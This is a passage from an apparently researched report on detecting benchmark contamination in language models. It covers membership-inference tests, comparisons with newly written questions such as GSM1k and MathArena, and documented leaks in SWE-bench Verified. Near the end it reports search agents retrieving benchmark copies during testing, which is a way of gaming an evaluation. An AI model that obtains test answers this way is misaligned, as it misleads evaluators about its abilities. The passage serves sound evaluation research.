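Suppose a text has ten tokens. The model gives eight of them a probability of 0.9 and the other two, perhaps "5,000" and "25" in our exam question, a probability of 0.01. The loss is 1.01, and the Min-K% score with k = 20 is 4.61. If training on the text raises the probability of each hard token to 0.05, the loss falls to 0.68 and the Min-K% score to 3.00. The easy tokens contribute almost nothing to the difference, so Min-K% leaves them out. A successor, Min-K%++, also compares each token's probability with those of the other tokens that could have come next.

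Researchers usually measure these methods by AUC, the chance that a random training text gets a more suspicious score than a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Duan and colleagues tried five methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile. Every AUC was below 0.6, except on computer code.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. Models train on most of their pretraining text only about once, so each text leaves a faint trace. And the boundary between seen and unseen text is blurred, because on average 39% of the seven-word runs in unseen scientific papers also occurred in the training data. Earlier studies had reported better results, but their unseen texts were newer than the training texts, so the methods may have been detecting a text's date rather than whether it was in the training data. Duan and colleagues also found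 that changing a few words in a training text was enough to make the methods classify it as unseen, so the methods could miss a copy of our question with "ft" in place of "feet".

These methods used little compute, and a stronger one might have worked. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to one billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web pages, so about half of the models had trained on any given page. For each page, their method, LiRA, fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of those that did not, then checks which curve better explains the loss of the model under test.

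Even with 128 such reference models per test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. It reached 0.8 for a model trained on ten passes through its data, so leaks may be easier to detect in post-training data that a developer repeats. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most suspicious for one model, 713 had been in the training data. Half the texts in the pool were training data, so a training text was about 2.5 times as likely as any other to be among those 1,000. If only 5% of a benchmark's questions had leaked and the test worked equally well, each suspicious question would have about a 12% chance of being a true leak.

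This method would take too much compute to use on a frontier model, and it is unclear how well the results apply to models hundreds of times larger. Hayes and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what methods that use less compute could achieve in the same setting.

### The missing false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To use a suspicious score as proof, an assessor has to know how often a model that never saw the text would produce such a score. Measuring this requires models trained in the same way without the text. Hayes and colleagues trained such models themselves, but an outside assessor doesn't have them.

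Zhang and colleagues name three approaches that avoid the problem: testing for canary data, watermarking the data, and extracting the data from the model. A canary works because its author chose it at random. Suppose benchmark authors draw 1,000 random codes, put one in their files and keep the other 999 secret. A model trained without the published code would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than all the others. Outsiders can therefore use a canary string too.

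### Testing a whole benchmark at once

The signal from one question is weak, so an assessor can combine the signals from a thousand questions. LLM Dataset Inference does this by computing several membership scores for every question in the suspect set and in a reference set that the model has certainly not seen. It then tests whether the suspect set looks more like training data than the reference set does. The two sets must come from the same distribution, or the test may detect a difference in style or difficulty rather than a leak.

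In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested this method and two others on 25 models, with data sets as small as real benchmarks. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. The table, tallied from their results, covers LLM Dataset Inference in three of their settings.

| Models | Data sets in training that the test flagged | Data sets not in training that the test flagged |
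|---|---|---|
| Pythia, on samples from its pretraining corpus | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| OLMo 2, on three benchmarks | 3 of 3 | 6 of 15 |
| Seven medical models, on two medical exams | 4 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

All six false alarms on OLMo 2 were for training questions from MMLU and DROP, which Zarzecki and colleagues say the model never trained on. They suspect the benchmarks' training and test questions differ in difficulty or style. But some of the alarms may have been correct, because the DROP training questions that the Allen Institute removed from Olmo 3's sources could have been in OLMo 2's too.

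The other two methods did worse in the first setting. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates an artificial reference set, but 2,000 texts were too few to train a good generator, and 12 of its 32 verdicts were right. CoDeC places another question from the same benchmark before each question and checks whether this helps the model predict the second one. If the extra question often doesn't help, the model has probably learned the benchmark's style. CoDeC flagged every data set in the first setting, including the 16 that the models had not trained on, because the training and test portions of a data set look alike. It may show that a model was trained on a particular kind of data, but EASA's rule concerns the exact portion that the applicant uses for testing.

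### The ordering test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to get a known false positive rate without training any models. If the order of a benchmark's questions is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other. A model that has trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The assessor proceeds as follows:

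1. Join the questions in their published order and add up the log probabilities of all the tokens.
2. Do the same for m random orders.
3. Count the random orders that are at least as probable as the published one, and call this number b.
4. Calculate p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If the assessor tries 999 random orders of the pilot's exam benchmark and the model gives the published order a higher probability than any of them, b is 0 and p is 1/1,000, or 0.001. For a model independent of the file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it would come first once in 1,000 tests on average. If 30 random orders had been more probable, p would be 0.031.

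With 999 random orders, p can never be lower than 0.001, however strong the evidence. Models also cannot process several thousand questions at once. Oren and colleagues therefore divide the file into about 50 groups of neighbouring questions, compare the score of the published order in each group with the average score of the shuffled orders, and test whether the average difference is above zero. If the published order scores 0.5 log units higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 across 50 groups, p is about 0.01.

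The guarantee holds only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. If the questions were numbered or grouped by topic, the published order would be easier to predict than a shuffled one, even for a model that had never seen it. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files because the test flagged them for models that could not have trained on them. Benchmark developers can prevent this by shuffling the questions once before publication and saying so.

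*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to models with seven billion parameters and flagged several multilingual benchmarks, including XQUAD. XQUAD has several questions about each passage, and the text is easier to predict when questions about the same passage stay together. This could explain the result, although the test flagged the post-trained version of Gemma, a Google model, but not the base version. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) compares base and post-trained models to find out at which stage a leak occurred.

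An assessor also has to allow for the number of tests. Someone who tests a clean model on 50 benchmarks and flags every p below 0.05 has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Oren and colleagues ran 38 tests on five public models. The lowest p was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on an easy science exam. That is only just below 0.0013, the usual threshold corrected for 38 tests, so they treat the result with caution.

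To measure the test's power, its chance of detecting a real leak, Oren and colleagues planted benchmarks in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The p-value was below one in a billion for benchmarks planted ten or more times. For the three benchmarks planted only once, it was between 0.16 and 0.48, so the test did not detect these leaks. Detection became reliable at around four copies.

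Those copies were whole files in the published order. The test cannot detect a forum thread with one exam question, a translation in a different order, or a set of post-training tasks that the developer shuffled before each pass. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A positive result doesn't show that the score is too high, because a model can also learn the order of a file that has questions but no answers.

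### Asking the model to finish a question

Completion tests need only the model's text output. The assessor gives the model the first part of a test question and checks whether it produces the rest. Oren and colleagues describe a version in which Golchin and Surdeanu used GPT-4 to judge how close each completion was to the original.

The result of a completion test depends on which part of the question the model has to supply. Given "An airfield has a pressure altitude of 5,000 feet and an air temperature of", almost any model could write a temperature and ask for the density altitude. Producing exactly 25 °C would be slightly surprising, and matching the exact values in hundreds of questions would be very hard to explain without a leak. This is probably why Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as proof, while Oren and colleagues note that tests relying on approximate matches have no guaranteed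 false positive rate.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, discusses a variant called TS-Guessing, which hides a wrong answer option and asks the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject helps a model find the right answer but should not help it reproduce the wording of a wrong one. Suppose our question offers 2,600, 6,100, 7,400 and 8,000 feet. A strong model that had never seen the question could still guess 2,600 by subtracting the correction instead of adding it, or 8,000 by using 25 degrees instead of 20. It would have no reason to guess 6,100, so only filling in that option would be good evidence of a leak.

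A failed completion test is much weaker evidence. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that LiRA had correctly identified. They estimate that even the easiest one would take about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% probability. A model's probabilities can therefore show traces of a training text that the model would almost never reproduce.

### Reasoning models

All these methods look for differences between questions the model saw and questions it didn't. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten of them on models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. They trained models on half of a benchmark's questions and tried to tell the two halves apart. Some methods worked at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning on other questions weakened them, in several cases almost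 to the level of guessing, while the models' benchmark scores remained inflated. When the leak came at the end of training, nearly all the methods performed close to chance.

Wang and colleagues argue that such a model learns ways of reasoning that also make it more confident on similar questions it has never seen, which closes the gap that the detectors measure. Their models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and two of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions, so the individual figures are noisy. The overall pattern is still worrying, because developers now routinely train frontier models with reinforcement learning and could remove most of the evidence without meaning to.

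### Presence or effect

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) does not look for traces of training data. It defines contamination as a score higher than the model's performance on a similar benchmark would predict, whatever the cause. The similar benchmark may contain rewritten versions of the original questions, new questions of the same type, or questions from a different test of the same skill.

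ConStat runs about 20 other models on both benchmarks and fits a curve that converts a score on the similar benchmark into an expected score on the original, which corrects for any difference in difficulty. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the similar benchmark, which gives an expected score of 37%. It scores 72% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. The method then repeats the calculation with resampled models and questions to see how easily chance could produce such a gap.

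In trials on 61 small models that the researchers had fine-tuned on benchmark questions, ConStat detected 89% of the leaks that depended on exact wording and 98% of those that depended on the particular questions. The best methods that look for benchmark questions in the training data detected 85% and 71%, even with thresholds tuned on clean questions that a real assessor wouldn't have.

Dekoninck and colleagues prefer their definition for several reasons. Web-scale data contain examples of almost any task, so it is hard to say what counts as presence. Presence may also be harmless, as Meta found for the half of Natural Questions that overlapped with its training data. And a definition based on presence excludes score inflation from repeated selection on the test set, which ConStat could detect.

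The main drawback of ConStat for an assessor is that it measures a model only against other models. If the reference models trained on the same leaked questions, the expected score rises and hides the inflation. Dekoninck and colleagues call this conservative because it makes false accusations less likely, but an assessor who wants to rule out a leak needs a test that errs in the other direction. Adding a new reference model could also change the verdict on an unchanged model.

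ConStat may also miss effects that matter for safety. If half the test leaked, a measured failure rate of 1% could fall to 0.5%. On 2,000 questions that is a difference of ten answers, which a comparison with 20 other models would probably not detect. Under EASA's definition, the applicant would have broken the rule against common data points even if no one could measure the effect.

The definitions also give different results for Wang and colleagues' reasoning models. ConStat counts gains from training on leaked questions as real skill to the extent that they carry over to new questions, which seems right for comparing models. For certification, presence is the better definition, because the applicant can commit to it before testing and an assessor can check it against records. ConStat would still be useful as a second check on whether a score supports the applicant's claim.

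### What a positive or negative result is worth

A test's true positive rate, t, is the share of leaked benchmarks it flags, and its false positive rate, f, is the share of clean benchmarks it flags. A flag multiplies the odds that the benchmark leaked by t/f, and a result with no flag multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f).

Suppose an assessor starts with even odds of a leak and runs the ordering test with a threshold of 0.001, so f is 0.001. The values of t here are illustrative. If the benchmark's file was copied many times, t might be 90%. A flag then raises the probability of a leak from 50% to 99.9%, and a result without a flag lowers it to 9%. If the leak consists of a few copies in a scrambled order, t might be only 5%. A flag would still raise the probability to 98%, but a result without a flag would lower it only to 49%.

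The assessor knows f from the design of the test, but t depends on how the questions leaked, which the assessor doesn't know. A positive result can therefore refute independence without any knowledge of the training data, while a negative result rules out only the kinds of leak that the test would have found. Oren and colleagues describe an extreme case in which someone hides an encrypted copy of the benchmark in the model's parameters. The model would depend on the benchmark, but hardly any test could detect this.

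A positive result is weak evidence of a leak when the false-positive rate f is high or unknown. On OLMo 2, LLM Dataset Inference flagged 40% of the supposedly clean data sets, so even if it caught every leak, a flag would raise the probability of one from 50% to only 71%. On the medical models it had no false alarms but missed ten of 14 leaks, so the absence of a flag would lower the probability from 50% to 42%. Zarzecki and colleagues infer from such a result that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on the training questions of GSM-8K. That conclusion seems too strong, given how often the test missed leaks in the medical models.

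A negative result can lower the probability of a leak from 50% to 1% only if the test has a true positive rate of about 99% for every kind of leak the assessor considers plausible. None of the tests described here comes close to that rate for paraphrases, single copies or reasoning models. Running several tests helps only if they miss different leaks, and most of these tests rely on the same token probabilities.

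*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that auditors record what kind of contamination they looked for, what access they had, which data they used to calibrate the detector, how they analysed false positives, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. The list omits the detector's true positive rate on leaks planted in a comparable model.

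## Comparing scores on old and newly written questions

An assessor who can't see the training data can also compare the model's scores on a public benchmark and on newly written questions of the same difficulty. If the model scores 80% on the benchmark and 70% on the new questions, the obvious explanation is that it trained on the benchmark questions. The comparison needs only the model's answers, so it works even with commercial services that hide token probabilities.

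The difficulty lies in making the two tests comparable. The gap between the scores has several parts:

gap = (E₁ − E₂) + D + sampling error

E₁ is the model's gain on the old test from training on it or on similar material, and E₂ is the corresponding gain on the new test. D is how much easier the old test would be than the new one for a model with no such exposure. The assessor wants E₁, but the gap equals E₁ only if the other terms are zero.

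### What else can cause a gap

D covers more than the number of steps in a problem. The new questions may differ in style or mix of topics, and their answer key may be more accurate. If 3% of the old answers are wrong, a clean model that can solve 90% of the problems loses about 2.7 points on the old test, which would hide the same amount of inflation.

Wording alone can have a large effect on scores. *CleanScore* (2026) reanalysed the answers published with ConStat, the comparison method described above, for 47 public models and 74 small models that researchers had deliberately contaminated or kept clean. On HellaSwag, clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original questions than on paraphrases of them. An assessor who ignored this effect would have wrongly judged all the clean models contaminated.

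To estimate D, evaluators can give both tests to people or models known not to have seen the old one and measure the gap between their scores. After correcting for a control, *CleanScore* found a gap of 18.7 points for models trained on the test questions and −1.2 points for models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate practice questions. For models trained on the paraphrased test, the gap was −9.1 points, because exposure to the new questions had raised E₂ and made these contaminated models look cleaner than uncontaminated ones.

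Sampling error also affects both scores. With 1,000 questions in each test and accuracy near 80%, it alone can produce a gap of 3.5 points.

### GSM1k, a new version of an old test

The best-known comparison concerns GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a matching set called GSM1k. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who questioned membership inference.) They built it as follows:

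1. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote a new problem with the same number, without using a language model.
2. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the answer. If they disagreed with the writer, the team discarded the problem. This and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375.
3. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than the old ones, so the team dropped some until the two distributions matched. This left 1,205.

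The team then checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

The last two checks are weaker than they look. People differed by about one in how many problems they solved, so the timed test could have missed a modest difference in difficulty. The largest version of GPT-2, one of the two older models, solved under 1% of either set, so its scores could hardly show a difference.

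The table shows some of the results, which date from 2024. The scores in the last column come from a prompt with worked examples from outside GSM8K and a slightly different answer format.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
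| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

With the first prompt, the drop was more than 1.96 standard errors for 17 of the 63 models. Chance would produce about two such drops, so some models really did worse on the new questions. But the prompt changes the results for individual models. Phi-3 Medium looks overfitted with one prompt but not with the other, and the reverse is true of Gemini 1.5 Pro. An assessor would have to choose the prompt before seeing any scores.

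Several Claude models scored higher on GSM1k than on GSM8k, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that GSM1k is slightly easier. If so, D is negative and the drops in score understate the effect of exposure.

A drop in score does not show that the test questions were in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that models with larger drops tended to assign higher probabilities to the GSM8K test questions, but the relationship was loose. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model built on synthetic data, which may have carried over GSM8K's reasoning steps without its problems. The score of Llemma, an open mathematics model, barely dropped, even though its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data.

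*Excess Separability* points out that the drops could equally come from imperfect matching or from habits that suit GSM8K's style. It proposes training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart by their surface features. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the sets are well matched on those features. Otherwise, its weights show which features differ. This test is more demanding than the odd-one-out test because a program can detect small differences that people miss.

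GSM1k is of little use for detecting contamination in newer frontier models because its problems are too easy for them. If a model would score 97% without contamination, a leak of half the test adds at most 1.5 points, barely more than the sampling error of the gap between its scores on the old and new questions. Zhang and colleagues also committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025, so later models may have been trained on it.

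### Changing the names and numbers

GSM1k's annotators cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 for each problem in the final set. Turning an old question into a template is a cheaper way to get new ones. In the density-altitude question, a program could vary the 5,000 feet and the 25 °C and calculate each new answer.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) compared model scores on 100 GSM8K test questions with scores on new variants of the same questions. They made 50 variants of each question by replacing names and numbers, then tested 25 models. For 21 of them, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of variant scores. They suggested contamination as one explanation. Changing only the names had little effect, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. For GPT-4o, the drop was negligible.

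In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran the experiment on 20 of the open models. Because the 5,000 variants come from only 100 templates, they used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, and resampled whole templates to estimate the uncertainty. Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

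They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. After they adjusted for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. GSM1k's designers had removed this confound by discarding problems with large answers.

The re-test weakens the case for contamination but does not rule it out. If no model's performance had changed, about one of the 20 should have passed the significance threshold by chance, and eight did. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to be easy, many models would have shown a drop. Długosz and colleagues found only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, for which they had no better explanation than patterns learned in training. They tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters.

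An altered-number test detects a memorised answer much better than a memorised method, because the templates preserve the solution steps. A model that trained on the density-altitude question with its working could apply the same steps to a field at 6,000 feet. Its E₂ would then be nearly as large as its E₁ despite the leak.

Templates can also make questions harder, so a lower score may not be evidence of a leak. In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to each problem, such as that some of the fruit was smaller than average, and scores fell by up to 65 points. Even a model that had never seen the original questions could do worse on these versions, because the originals contain no such remarks.

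### Contests held after training

A third approach uses questions written after the developer trained the model. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven 2025 mathematics competitions, usually within hours or days of each contest. The contests produce new problems every year, which their organisers check for originality.

The strongest evidence comes from models released before a contest, because they could not have trained on that year's paper, even if they trained on earlier ones. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 81.7% on the AIME of February 2025, close to the 84.4% scored by the top 1% of human participants.

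MathArena also compared the 2024 and 2025 papers, using human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. If contestants at a given percentile scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, a model that scored 50% in 2025 should have scored about 60% in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on AIME 2024, and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent student tournament.

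Human results are an imperfect control because the problems that are difficult for models differ from those that are difficult for people. On average, MathArena's models solved 69% of number theory problems but only 49% of combinatorics problems, so a change in the mix of topics could lower a model's score without affecting people much. But if three of the 30 problems changed from number theory to combinatorics, a model's score would fall by only about two percentage points. This cannot explain a 20-point excess, and it is hard to see why such a change would affect AIME but not HMMT. Exposure to the 2024 paper, or repeated tuning against it, is the better explanation.

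Comparisons without a control are much less convincing. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a set of small reasoning models scored 2 to 13 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. But each score typically had a spread of about five points, and a harder 2025 exam would also have lowered all the models' scores.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports a larger drop for a model with a training cutoff of July 2024, which scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on the 30 from 2025. The paper attributes the drop to harder or less familiar problems, because the model failed to finish its reasoning more often on the new ones but was always right when it did finish. However, a model might finish old problems more often because it has seen them. On the old problems, 6.6% of the unfinished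 attempts still gave the right answer, which the paper attributes to partial memorisation. None did on the 2025 problems, but with only 19 unfinished attempts there, the chance of seeing none would be 27% even if the rate were the same.

### Near-copies of new problems

Newly written problems sometimes resemble ones already online. The MathArena team used an AI research tool to search the web for earlier versions of the AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 problems. It found similar problems for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one HMMT problem. One match was a Quora question asking for which bases b the number b + 7 divides 9b + 7 without a remainder. Others were on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The tool may have missed some matches.

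Balunovic and colleagues say that these were mostly easier problems and did not affect the overall results. By the worst-case formula from earlier, if o1 had answered all eight correctly only because of the near-copies, its accuracy on the other 22 would still be (0.817 − 0.267) / 0.733, or 75%. A weaker model with a score of 50% would fall to 32%. The near-copies therefore do not change the main finding about strong models, but they could account for much of a weak model's score.

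The small size of the contests is a bigger limitation. MathArena asked each model every question four times and counted the 120 answers as independent, which gives o1 a margin of error of about 7 points. If a model tends to get a problem right every time or wrong every time, the effective sample size is closer to 30, the number of problems, and the margin of error is closer to 14 points.

### Programming and software engineering

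*LiveCodeBench* (2024) applies the same idea to programming by continually adding new problems. It reported signs of contamination and possible overfitting to HumanEval. Since every problem has a date, an assessor can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. Difficulty can vary from month to month here too, so the comparison needs a second model with a different cutoff. If both models do worse on the newer problems, those problems are probably harder. If only the model with the earlier cutoff does worse, exposure during training is the more likely explanation.

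Software-engineering tests, which ask a model to fix real faults in existing programs, can be refreshed with newly reported faults. The new date gives less protection against contamination here, because the program around the fault may have been public for ten years, and the model may have trained on its code, its documentation and hundreds of earlier fixes. This is like testing the runway detector on a new landing at an airport from its training data. A good score supports the claim that the model can maintain that program, but gives little information about how well the model would work on a company's private code.

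Each refresh also makes scores harder to compare over time. If one model scores 60% on the January set and another 65% on the June set, the assessor can't tell whether the second model is better until someone runs both on the same problems.

### How long the evidence lasts

If a contest took place after the last data used to train a model was collected, that is strong evidence that the model did not train on exact copies of the questions. An advertised training cutoff may refer only to pretraining, while the developer continues to add post-training data for months. A company could also update a commercial model between the contest and the test. Balunovic and colleagues consider this unlikely because they test models soon after each contest, and they mark any model released after a contest. GPT-5, which scored 95% on AIME 2025, came out six months after it, so the contest date is weaker evidence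 against copying for GPT-5 than for o1. An assessor would need the date of the last data used at any stage of training for the exact version under test, and would have to switch off web search.

With that information, a post-cutoff test would come close to satisfying the first half of EASA's definition, the absence of common data. The date provides much less evidence of statistical independence, because the same organisation runs the AIME each year. A model trained on 40 years of papers therefore has the same kind of advantage as one trained on a single examiner's questions.

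The evidence applies to only one training run. Contest questions go online within days, so a developer who collects training data a month later may pick them up along with the solutions. The earlier model's score remains valid, but the next model's score on the same questions no longer proves anything. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues more generally that this kind of contamination is a property of a training run, so nobody can certify at release that a benchmark is free of it.

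Contamination can become a concern within months of a benchmark's publication. The developer of a benchmark of questions about company reports kept the questions and answers off the web until publishing it in late 2025. When *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested 20 models on it some months later, the paper treated partial contamination as a real possibility and compared models with different training cutoffs to check for it. An aviation applicant with the same concern would have to collect a new test set every time the supplier released a new version of the model.

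### Two readings of small gaps

Frontier models have mostly shown small gaps. In 2024, GPT-4o's score fell by 0.2 points on GSM1k. *GIM* (2026), a new benchmark with public and private parts, found that the scores of 47 model configurations on the two parts correlated at about 0.97, and that no model did noticeably better on the public part.

One possible explanation is that contamination matters less for strong models. A model that can already solve a problem gains little from having seen it, so E₁ is small even if the whole test leaked. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation rather than more careful data cleaning by frontier developers. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without signs of overfitting, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If this explanation is right, a small gap on an easy test does not imply a small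 gap on a hard one, where a strong model can still gain a lot from a leak.

The other reading is that E₁ and E₂ are both large and cancel out. GSM1k's writers worked from GSM8K examples, and the team discarded problems until the two sets matched. A closer match makes D smaller, but it also gives a larger advantage on the new test to a model that trained on thousands of imitations of the old one. Frontier developers can afford a lot of such practice material. The GIM result fits this reading too, since both parts came from the same project. The GIM comparison may also have been made too early to reveal a leak, because models tested around the time of a benchmark's release have had little chance to train on its public part.

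There is some evidence that current frontier models have seen older benchmarks. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill them in. All three succeeded substantially more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. Older tests may also have more predictable answer options, which could explain some of the gap, and the gap doesn't show that having seen a benchmark raised any model's score.

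An assessor could test the two readings by comparing a model's scores on altered versions of the old questions, on new questions by the same writers, and on questions that other people wrote for a different syllabus, using a clean reference model to estimate D for each test. Scores should fall as the tests become less like the original if practice on imitations explains the high scores, but hold up if the model has the skill. A suitable reference model is hard to find, because the models known to predate a benchmark are usually too weak to answer its questions.

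## Documented leaks and test-set overuse in public benchmarks

A gap between scores on old and new questions rarely shows what caused it. But in a few cases, investigators have learned how a test stopped being independent by reading a model's answers or search logs. In the best-known case, the test problems were in the training data.

### SWE-bench Verified: problems seen in training

SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each pairs a fault reported on the code-sharing site GitHub with the change a programmer later made to fix it. The model gets the fault report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. It succeeds if the changed code passes a set of tests the model cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench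 Verified, which became a standard score to report with a new model.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on this benchmark, both because models had seen some of the problems in training and because many of the tests were faulty.

OpenAI first noticed the exposure when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem statement doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1, the kind of detail that appears in Django's release notes.

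OpenAI then looked for exposure systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, fix and tests for each problem. GPT-5 then questioned GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns to see whether they could supply details it had not revealed. A judge model graded the replies, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the strongest examples. All three models reproduced the human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

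The published examples are not equally convincing. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identifier and produced the new rule for checking usernames, along with the line numbers of the change, which nobody could infer from an identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, but the fix deleted that comment and the code below it, so both were already in the project's public code, which the benchmark gives to every model. This example shows that the model trained on the project, but not that it trained on the fix. GPT-5.2 received part of the problem description and wrote the correct fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention but that a good programmer might also have added.

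The Gemini example breaks EASA's rule against common data. The release notes are harder to judge because they describe the fix but don't copy the problem, and any working Django programmer would have read them. In both cases the information was public before the benchmark existed, so a canary string would not have helped.

OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model had seen, or how much the exposure raised its score. The 31 near-impossible tasks allow a rough estimate. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 solved all 31 only because of exposure, its score of about 80% would otherwise have been about 74%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. Exposure could account for a gain of that size, but OpenAI has not shown that it does. The estimate also ignores any help that exposure may have given on ordinary tasks.

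### SWE-bench Verified: faulty tests

The second finding concerns scoring and does not depend on contamination. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail of one particular solution, such as the name of a new function that the description never mentions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't request. For example, one mathematics task describes a single fault, but its tests cover three.

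OpenAI audited only the problems on which a model had struggled, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 of the 138 audited problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, not far above the best published score.

A model that has seen the fix can pass a test that requires a name not given in the task, while a clean model will usually fail it. Faulty tests therefore lower the scores of clean models and can give exposed models an advantage. Passing such a test also suggests exposure, just as choosing the arbitrary wrong option of 6,100 feet would in the density-altitude question.

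Other criticism of the benchmark mostly concerns its grading. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* without giving a reason. The page repeats an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems contain errors, a rate Epoch AI had described in its review as relatively low. OpenAI's audit implies a rate of at least 16%. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three of the projects review fixes that had passed the automatic tests, and concluded that the maintainers would not accept many of the fixes. The tests are therefore too strict in some places and too lenient in others. Neither the error estimate nor METR's review shows whether models had seen the problems.

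OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same search for exposure found fewer and milder cases in that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. This makes the result for SWE-bench Verified more credible, since the method does not find severe contamination in every benchmark. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. For the longer term, OpenAI favours privately written tests, but access to these can also be disputed, as happened with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

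### Answers found during the test

Other documented leaks happened at test time. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 very hard questions written by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA. They then checked whether the agents had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts data sets.

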